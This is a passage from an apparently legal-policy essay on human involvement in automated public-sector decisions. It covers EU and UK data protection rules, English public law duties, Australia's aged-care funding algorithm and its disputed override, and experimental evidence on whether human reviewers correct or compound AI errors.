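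Article 22A adopts the regulators' phrase, treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The special rules cover "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, uses "ADM" only for decisions that meet both conditions, so the term excludes a system that recommends refusals to an officer who considers them attentively.

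Article 22B keeps strict limits on significant automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. The organisation needs the person's explicit consent. Without it, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or permitted by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. For most other data, an organisation no longer needs an exception to make significant decisions by automated means.

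Under the safeguards in article 22C, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. The power could add useful detail, but it also lets a government that runs the benefit system influence which of its own decisions need safeguards.

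The ICO consulted on draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the draft places systems that only apply rules already set by a human outside the scheme, such as a shop's system that accepts or declines payment cards by type. Under the draft, the same decision may be significant for some people and trivial for others, and an organisation that can't reliably tell who is in which group should give everyone the safeguards.

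The payment card example is sensible, but the principle behind it could exclude many benefit decisions from the scheme. The five-question disability form is a set of rules that people wrote in advance, and a program merely applies them. If that puts it outside the scheme, the woman whose sister is moving abroad has no right to human intervention under article 22C, although she needs it more than most claimants. The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with article 22A, which depends on human involvement in taking *the decision*, because whoever wrote the form took no part in deciding her claim.

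### The disability claim under both sets of rules

The EU and UK rules would probably apply as follows to the five ways of handling the disability claim.

| How the agency handles the claim | EU article 22 | UK articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Software calculates the weekly rate | Probably doesn't apply, since an officer settles the facts that determine the rate | Don't apply, on the ICO's draft |
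| AI summarises the file | Doesn't apply, unless the summary in effect determines the outcome | Don't apply if the officer makes a real judgement |
| AI recommends an outcome | Applies if the officer draws strongly on the recommendation | Apply if the officer's involvement isn't meaningful |
| AI's outcome stands unless an officer intervenes | Applies, at least to files nobody opens | Apply, at least to files nobody opens |
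| AI decides alone | Applies | Apply |

EU and UK rules differ most when AI recommends an outcome. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU focused on how much weight the score carried, whereas the UK legislation focuses on what the person contributed. If an officer spends ten minutes reading each file but follows the recommendation 97% of the time, her reading probably counts as meaningful involvement in the UK, but a claimant in the EU could still argue that the recommendation was decisive. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Austrian court based its 2025 decision on what advisers contributed, and UK courts may take account of *SCHUFA* even though it doesn't bind them.

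If an officer has five days to stop each refusal, the agency in both places owes safeguards to claimants whose files nobody opened, but perhaps not to those whose files an officer examined. To treat the two groups differently, it would need a reliable record of who examined which files. Giving everyone the safeguards is simpler, and it follows the ICO's suggestion for organisations that can't tell which people a decision affects significantly.

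When AI alone decides a disability claim, an EU agency needs a law that authorises the automated decision, contains safeguards and serves a substantial public interest. A British agency needs much the same, because the claim involves health data and Article 22B therefore excludes it from most of the new freedom to automate decisions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* draws this distinction between a relaxed regime for ordinary data and more onerous rules for sensitive data. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many benefit decisions, so the British agency would mainly have to show a substantial public interest and provide the safeguards.

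The British reform makes more difference to a decision that uses no sensitive data, such as a penalty for a late tax return. An EU tax authority needs legislation that authorises a solely automated penalty. The British tax authority can meet the data protection rules by providing the article 22C safeguards, but it still needs a separate legal power to impose a penalty by computer.

### The Digital Omnibus

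In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the existing exceptions. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

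The change of wording makes little difference, because "allowed only if" and "prohibited unless" permit the same decisions. The contract point would matter to lenders and insurers but would do very little for the disability agency, which would still need a law with safeguards.

Member states were not persuaded. The first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU legislation, was dated 20 February 2026 and appeared to drop the changes to article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed this. The Council presidency presented a further revision on 27 May, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. In June, Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council for cutting back the reform and leaving more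 of the interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had, in his view, made reform necessary.

The Council's text is a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree before anything changes. Austria's data protection authority predicted in the *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03* (2025) that the negotiations would take at least two to three years. An agency planning a system now should work from the existing article 22 and *SCHUFA*.

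### What a few minutes of human attention can remove

Under both article 22 and its British replacement, a decision gets either all of the safeguards or none, depending on which side of a threshold it falls. Samiul Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) points out that the article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome.

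Lawyers already present this to clients as a choice. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers either to accept that their process is automated and apply the safeguards, or to ensure that a human is meaningfully involved. This advice is not improper, and some employers will respond by giving people real control. But the choice also creates an incentive to add as little human involvement as the law will accept.

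Suppose the disability agency's system handles 100,000 claims a year and refuses 40,000. If the agency accepts that the system makes the decisions, and half the refused claimants ask for human intervention that takes thirty minutes each, officers will spend 10,000 hours on those requests. If an officer instead spends four minutes checking every claim before the letter goes out, the total is about 6,700 hours. The checks take a third less time, and if they count as meaningful, the agency doesn't owe any claimant the safeguards.

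A court might well find that four minutes is not enough, but only if someone brings a case. The agency first judges its own process, much as US agencies decide for themselves whether AI is the "principal basis" for an outcome. If it concludes that its officers are meaningfully involved, it doesn't send the notice that article 22C would otherwise require. A claimant who doesn't know that a system recommended her refusal then has little reason to ask how long the officer spent on her case. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

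The defence of the threshold is that a careful officer already provides what the safeguards are for, which is partly true. A claimant has less need of human intervention after a decision if an officer has already studied her file. But even a careful officer may not tell her that AI was involved, or give her a chance to answer a mistaken summary of her evidence. Benefit claimants often have appeal rights under other legislation, which limits the damage, but they still have to know what to appeal about. It would make more sense for human involvement to relax only the requirement of human intervention and leave the other safeguards in place.

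*SCHUFA* reduces the problem in the EU, because adding an official makes no difference if she draws strongly on the score. But the ruling keeps the threshold and makes it harder to predict where it lies. *When is a decision automated?* argues that such legal definitions miss systems that assist officials without replacing them, and proposes classifying systems to identify the rights each one puts at risk. In Britain, if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, the claimant must rely on ordinary public law. Samiul Huq argues that this law may require the official to inquire into the system's reliability.

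## What officials must do when AI recommends the outcome

Under English law, an official may rely heavily on advice, but she must make the decision herself and know enough to make it properly. The courts established these duties long before software gave advice, and both apply when the advice comes from a recommendation system. However, an officer can't ask for clarification of a risk score as she could with a human adviser's recommendation.

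### Dictation and rubber stamps

An official acts under dictation when she lets someone else's view settle a matter the law assigns to her. The housing minister in *Lavender* did this by treating the agriculture minister's objection as final. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held the condition invalid because it handed the council's power to a body with no legal authority. But in *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court upheld a similar condition that let the council make exceptions.

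By the same reasoning, the disability agency may follow a system's recommendation by default if its officers are really free to depart from it. A manager who told them to refuse every claim scoring below 30 would be dictating the result.

Rubber-stamping differs from dictation because the official is free to disagree but never considers whether she should. Sales gives the example of a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. An officer who accepts sixty recommendations a day without opening the files does much the same. Rubber-stamping is harder to prove, since there is no instruction to produce in court. English judicial review rarely involves cross-examination, so claimants mostly rely on the agency's duty of candour, which obliges it to explain the relevant facts fully to the court. Useful facts would include how long officers spend on a file and how often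 they disagree with the system.

### Lord Sales's conditions for relying on AI

Sales thinks an official could lawfully rely on an automated system if she can show that she exercised meaningful rather than token oversight, that she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she considered all the relevant data.

These conditions closely resemble the European regulators' test for whether a decision is "solely automated", but failing them has different consequences. An agency whose decision is solely automated under data protection law owes the claimant certain safeguards or needs a legal exception, whereas a court may set aside a decision that fails the public law conditions. So an agency that avoids the article 22C safeguards by saying that its officers are meaningfully involved may later have to prove it in a legal challenge to the decision.

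The condition about relevant data is the most demanding. Read literally, it would stop an officer from deciding on the basis of an AI summary, though ministers have always decided from summaries that their staff wrote. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a minister had approved a grant of land to Aboriginal owners without considering a mining company's submissions about how the grant would affect it, because his department's summary left them out. The High Court of Australia held that he had failed to consider something the statute required him to consider, even though he did not know about the omission.

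An AI summary that left out the sister's letter could undermine a disability decision in the same way. The UK Home Office's 2025 evaluation of its pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines that tool, and another that searches asylum policy, under public, human rights, equality and data protection law. A sensible reading of Sales's condition is that an officer may start from a summary but must have access to the file and time to consult it.

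Sales also lists what courts should check that the human decision-maker considered:

- whether the factors the system uses have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision;
- how accurately the system performs in live use;
- how much matters outside the system should count;
- how uncertain the causal links are between the system's inputs and its prediction.

A disability officer can consider the third of these in each case, for instance when she reads that the sister is about to move abroad. She can't investigate the other three between claims, so someone else at the agency has to do that and tell her the result.

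### The duty to make reasonable inquiries

English law already requires officials to inform themselves before they decide. The leading case, *Tameside* (1976), began when a newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to replace selective grammar schools with comprehensives. This left it little time to choose pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the old plan.

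The House of Lords ruled against the minister. As Samiul Huq explains, Lord Diplock first considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question, which was whether the difficulties made it *unreasonable* to go ahead, not whether the selection process would be satisfactory. Lord Diplock then considered whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage without them.

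Later courts have applied the duty cautiously. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that what to look into, and how far, was mainly up to the public authority. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, a very forgiving test known in English law as the *Wednesbury* standard. But in *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal repeated that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that the authority has the information it needs.

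### Inquiring into the system itself

Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the official must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far these inquiries must go depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. An officer who checks a score after making up her mind needs to know less about the system than one who starts from the score and looks for reasons to disagree.

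A reliable system can still be unsuitable for a particular decision. One that accurately predicts which claimants will still be receiving disability support in two years might be unsuitable for deciding whether a claimant's condition "substantially limits" her daily life now. Sales makes the related point that an official who uses an output for a decision it was never meant to support may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account.

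Paul Craig, who wrote the textbook *Administrative Law*, goes further, arguing that courts should expect more thorough inquiries when an AI system has played a large part in a decision. He doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is enough and suggests more searching review where AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Samiul Huq replies that courts don't need a new standard because existing law already forbids irrational decisions. Huq argues that if an authority relies substantially on an AI recommendation, information about the system may be so central that deciding without it is irrational.

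The two approaches would often lead to the same result. If the disability agency buys a system and never asks how it was tested, it should lose under either. The results could differ if the vendor supplies a report showing 94% agreement with officials on past claims, and the agency reads it and stops there, although the report does not cover unusual claims. Under the *Wednesbury* standard, the agency might well win, because it made an inquiry and it is mainly for the agency to decide how far to go. Under Craig's approach, a judge could consider whether the testing was good enough for decisions about money that disabled people live on.

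Craig has the better argument for decisions of that kind. Officials can usually judge whether a human adviser is any good, and the forgiving standard reflects some trust in that judgement. Most officials can't judge a model in the same way, and an agency that hopes to save money on staff has a reason not to examine the model closely. The drawback is that judges would have to assess technical evidence, which Sales already expects to strain a procedure built around written statements and short time limits.

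Neither approach can sensibly require every officer to test the model herself. The agency could test it once for all its officers, and again whenever the vendor changes it. The officers would then need to know the results, including which kinds of claim the model handles badly.

### Non-exclusivity in Italy and oversight in the EU AI Act

Italian judges developed a similar duty in a dispute over teaching posts. The education ministry had used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts across the country, and some were sent far from the provinces they had asked for, without explanation. In judgments of December 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that public bodies could use algorithms on certain conditions. One condition, non-exclusivity, requires the process to include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or contradicting the automated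 decision.

The word "capable" leaves room for a system that usually runs without human review. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 is stricter, allowing AI only as a support and making a person solely responsible for the result. It also requires public bodies to take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly, but they must do so with their existing resources. Giving officials sole responsibility without funding the time they need to review AI recommendations could easily lead them to approve those recommendations without checking them.

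Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give these people the necessary competence, training and authority.

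The AI Act's oversight duties do not require a person to make the decision. An agency could meet article 14 with a system that decides alone while a trained supervisor watches, if other law, such as article 22 of the GDPR, allowed it. The Act ensures that there is a way to depart from the system's output, but this helps an officer only if her agency lets her use it. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that include public benefits.

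### Canadian visa decisions prepared with software

Canada's immigration department processes many visa applications with Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and helps officers draft their notes. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian man who had been refused a work permit to start a business argued that the use of such software made the refusal unfair and unreasonable.

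The Federal Court rejected this. It accepted that the decision had "input assembled by artificial intelligence", but held that a visa officer had made it. The judge said a court reviewing the refusal should look at the record and the reasons, and uphold a reasonable decision whether or not AI had played a part, because doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

This approach has some merit because Canadian courts expect reasons that respond to the evidence, and they regularly set aside visa refusals that ignore what the applicant submitted. An officer who relied on a poor summary will sometimes reveal it by missing something important, and the applicant can then win without knowing anything about the software.

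It works less well when the reasons look fine. Someone who suspects that a tool marked her as a likely refusal will not find evidence of this in a well-written letter, and current language models write very good letters. The judge also treated the officer's role as settled because an officer had decided, which is the reasoning Butler criticises in the English delegation cases. Samiul Huq thinks the court should also consider whether the officer knew enough about the software to rely on it. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is more demanding than the court was, because it covers systems that assist an official.

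### How Australia's aged-care tool sets a funding level

All these duties depend on the official being free to depart from the recommendation. Legislation has taken most of that freedom away from officials who make decisions about home care for older Australians.

Support at Home, Australia's national home care programme, started on 1 November 2025. It has eight levels of ongoing funding, worth about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor visits or phones the older person and records their health, mobility and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). This takes clinical skill. The IAT contains 11 validated instruments, including tests of mobility, memory and depression, and the assessor uses those relevant to the case.

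An algorithm then calculates the level. Papers that the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers:

1. what the person can and cannot do;
2. how well her existing help meets her needs;
3. "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (statistical formulas based on data from earlier assessments). One official wrote in October 2025 that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it.

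Sections 65 and 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 give an official called an assessment delegate the power to approve an older person for services and decide their funding level. But section 78 requires the delegate to follow the Rules, and the department reads rule 81-10 as allowing only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces. If the algorithm produces level 5, an assessor who is sure that the person needs level 6 can't recommend it, and the delegate can't approve it.

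### The missing override

Early guidance promised assessors that they could override the assessment tool, but the department removed that option before the new programme began, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) attributes the change to a last-minute, unexplained amendment to the Rules that shocked the sector. A parliamentary hearing revealed that the government had not consulted care providers or consumer groups about it.

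The override button is still in the software, but assessors may use it only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. The manual published for 1 November expressly told them not to use it to move someone between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. When an assessor uses the button, the software prompts them for a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors, as part of managing those organisations' contracts. It promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

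Among the complaints the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing expected was that the change removed assessors' clinical judgement, so no one could know whether the algorithm would get the level right. The department planned to reply that the algorithm was built on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors still used their judgement when filling in the IAT, and that it would monitor and update the algorithm.

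Those 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and they are weaker support than the answer suggests. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, but not the model the department was building from it. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data was good enough for a system running alongside funding assessments, and thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. It treated as an important limitation on its opinion the possibility that a person might still make the final decision, and it did not examine whether the system was good enough without that person. The department later relied on the same data to defend a system in which nobody could change the level.

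A delegate who accepts the algorithm's level is probably not acting under dictation in the *Lavender* sense, because legislation can narrow a power until the delegate has nothing left to decide. But this defence works only if the Rules themselves determine the level, and they omit the equations in the third layer. A court might accept that the Rules can refer to a method kept elsewhere. If it didn't, delegates would have been treating the department's unpublished formulas as binding without legal authority.

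### What a review can change

An older person can ask the department to reconsider her level within 28 days of receiving the decision. A delegate can also request a correction within 42 days if the assessment contained an error. By early June 2026, people had made 989 requests for review in about seven months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Liao gives the main outcomes of the 606 requests that the department had finished:

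| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 decisions that reviewers either confirmed or changed, they changed almost 60%. This does not mean that 60% of all levels are wrong, because people with the strongest complaints are the most likely to request a review. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and only a small minority of people seek review.

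A reviewer who changes a level is presumably still bound by the Rules. She can find that the assessor recorded the wrong mobility score and have the level recalculated, but she can't accept every recorded answer and decide that the level is too low anyway. The review therefore helps someone whose assessor made a mistake much more than someone whose assessor recorded everything correctly and thought the result was wrong.

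### The minister's defence and the critics' case

Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said in March 2026 that the tool was "doing a good job". Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that he has pointed out that the previous system wrongly allocated A$4 billion. The department adds that funding is limited and that people with similar needs should get similar amounts. If assessors can raise the level of anyone they feel sorry for, people with less sympathetic assessors may wait longer or get less. An opponent of restoring the override, quoted by Aged Care Insite, said that giving assessors "unfettered discretion" would risk making the system less fair and slowing access to care.

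That is a good reason to have the tool and to monitor departures from it closely, but not to forbid them. The department could require written reasons for each override and check a sample, as it already planned to do for the overrides it still allows. The proposed discretion would also be limited to cases where an assessor's clinical judgement showed that the result was wrong, and general public law would still require her to act reasonably and for proper reasons.

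Critics argue that the algorithm is inaccurate as well as rigid. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt because assessors can't give a different answer even when they disagree. The tool repeatedly rated the needs of people with motor neurone disease as less urgent than they were, and in June 2026 the government gave them a separate priority pathway. Adrian Morgan, who manages a home care provider in Queensland, said 37% of its requests for higher levels now failed, compared with almost none before November 2025. His company earns more when clients have more funding, and some of the earlier approvals may have been among the errors the minister complained about, but the change is very large.

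Another criticism, also published by Aged Care Insite, is that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This is plausible, but errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out. The same errors would also affect an assessor who used these instruments and chose the level herself. The article's stronger point is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the care people need. Without such studies, neither side can say whether assessors or the algorithm would be right more often when they disagree.

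### The Ombudsman and the escalation pathway

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it and called for human oversight (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June, the government began a three-month review of the assessment tool but excluded human oversight from the review (Egan, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, 2026).

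Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm had got it wrong. The Senate passed the bill despite the government's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by 2 July Rae had promised his own mechanism. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes his plan, under which a clinical delegate could refer a complex case to the department when the funding level did not reflect the person's needs. The System Governor, the 2024 Act's title for the head of the department, could then change the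 result in "extenuating circumstances".

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that assessors had no legal authority to replace results they thought clinically inappropriate, and that the public could not tell how answers in the IAT led to a funding level. It said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had published information about the algorithm three weeks earlier, but the Ombudsman was not sure outside experts could reproduce results from it. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance a year earlier that experts could examine the model.

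In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The investigation did not test how accurate the algorithm's clinical results were. It criticised the system for giving staff no way to correct a bad result, however rare bad results may be.

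The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision whenever a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to its narrower pathway for complex cases. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee then called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due in the first half of that year.

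For now, assessors have effective authority over the answers entered into the IAT but not over the level it produces. An assessor's judgement about whether a client can safely shower alone may move the client up or down a level. This puts an honest assessor in a difficult position when she thinks the level is wrong, because she can change it only by recording the client's abilities differently. The delegate has formal authority over the level but can't choose a different one. Effective authority over the level lies with whoever wrote the Rules and the equations.

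The pathway will give the System Governor effective authority over the cases that reach her, while the delegate will gain only the power to make requests. The Ombudsman's proposal would give that authority to the delegate, who already signs the decision. It would also cover clients whose level is clinically wrong but whose circumstances are not exceptional. These clients may well be more common than those with exceptional circumstances, and under the government's plan nobody could raise their level unless the assessor had recorded something incorrectly.

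## Whether human review corrects machine errors

Letting Australia's aged care delegates override the algorithm would give them authority over a client's funding level. It might not make the levels more accurate, because delegates could also change results that were already correct.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the results that were right. After review, the errors that remain are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

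final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If the system errs in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects 30% of those errors, 7% of cases are still wrong. If she also overturns 5% of the correct results, she adds errors in another 4.5% of cases. The final error rate is then 11.5%, which is higher than without review. If she overturns only 2% of the correct results, she adds 1.8%, and the final rate is 8.8%.

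A reviewer who corrects a share *c* of a system's errors may also overturn a share *f* of its correct results. If the system's error rate is *e*, review removes as many errors as it adds when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*, or *f* = *ec*/(1 − *e*). Above this value of *f*, review adds more errors than it removes. For a given *c*, this limit falls as the system improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct results to overturn.

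| System's error rate | Limit on *f* if she catches 30% of errors | Limit on *f* if she catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

A reviewer who is willing to disagree with the system but can't tell good results from bad will overturn both at the same rate, so *c* equals *f*. She then helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

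The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a legislature can weigh them differently. The official who reheard every refused disability claim corrected 920 wrongful refusals but added 3,120 wrongful grants. Leaving aside the cost of her time, her review was worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is at least 3.4 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

### Benefits caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured something close to *c* and *f* in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help clients apply for programmes such as SNAP, the American food assistance scheme once called food stamps. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

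A control group of 31 answered the questions without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

The control group got 49% of the answers right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time got 76%, a large improvement, but they would have gained another 20 points or more by copying every suggestion. For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a correct suggestion and others an incorrect one:

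| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with an incorrect suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

The results on the easy questions are the most worrying. Three-quarters of the control group's answers to these questions were correct, compared with under a third of the answers from caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions evidently led many caseworkers to miss questions they could have answered correctly on their own.

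Over all 35 questions, the caseworkers corrected 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions (*c*) and rejected 27.1% of its correct ones (*f*). At those rates, they would have improved on the chatbot only if it had been wrong on more than 59% of the questions. This measure is harsh because the questions were harder than average and someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can still pick another wrong answer. But the caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were also almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They said they followed about 70% of its suggestions, and the rate didn't change noticeably with its quality.

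These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. They cover a dozen or more programmes, whereas government eligibility workers have more training in SNAP. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up, but a disability officer can compare a recommendation with the medical reports if she has time. The caseworkers' median time per question was about 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, so they don't seem to have spent extra time checking the suggestions.

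### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

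The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had done. Some professionals decided alone, and others saw recommendations from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told the professionals who used it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

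*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair system, while the generic system led to discrimination against women and against Italians. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either system as with none.

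*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Centre's summary for policymakers, emphasises that overseers were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. This is easy to misread, because they didn't follow either system much. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion (a tendency to disregard a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

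So a system can change the pattern of decisions even when people often override it. The professionals overrode the generic system freely, but their overrides didn't cancel out its bias against women. An agency that counted many overrides might wrongly conclude that its officials were correcting the system.

Hiring for a timed arithmetic test is very different from deciding a disability claim, but in interviews 13 of the professionals described pressures that an official would recognise. They said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and got no feedback on whether their decisions were right.

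### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023.

An algorithm or a human expert gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, the 605 participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, repeated that result but also found selective adherence, meaning that people were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

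The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so, officials can learn to resist selective adherence, though perhaps only while a scandal is fresh. The test for automation bias was also fairly narrow. It showed that people didn't trust a machine more than an expert, but they might have trusted both too much.

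Ben Green and Yiling Chen ran earlier experiments with risk assessments, which in criminal justice predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarises the results. Algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people usually make predictions worse when they depart from the advice. They also respond to it in racially biased ways.

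Evidence from officials at work is mixed. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their screening tool's errors. They had an advantage over Gosciak's caseworkers because they knew what the caller had alleged, whereas the tool's score came from historical records.

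Automation bias seems to depend on how realistic the study is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays small sums for short tasks, and these workers had no stake in getting the answer right. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. When other studies using experts in this way did find automation bias, it was much weaker.

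That is a good reason not to apply laboratory figures directly to a benefit office, though officials don't always have the expert's advantages. An officer with sixty claims a day has expertise and a stake in the outcome, but also a strong reason to finish quickly.

How well reviewers catch errors may also depend on the type of system. Most of the older research concerns scores or alerts, and a fluent written recommendation could be more persuasive than these, or easier to check. Of the public administration papers that Rystrøm and colleagues examined, 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Gosciak's experiment is one of the few to test language models on benefit rules, but the suggestions were brief answers to questions, not recommendations on a whole file.

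### What an override rate can show

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the category, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

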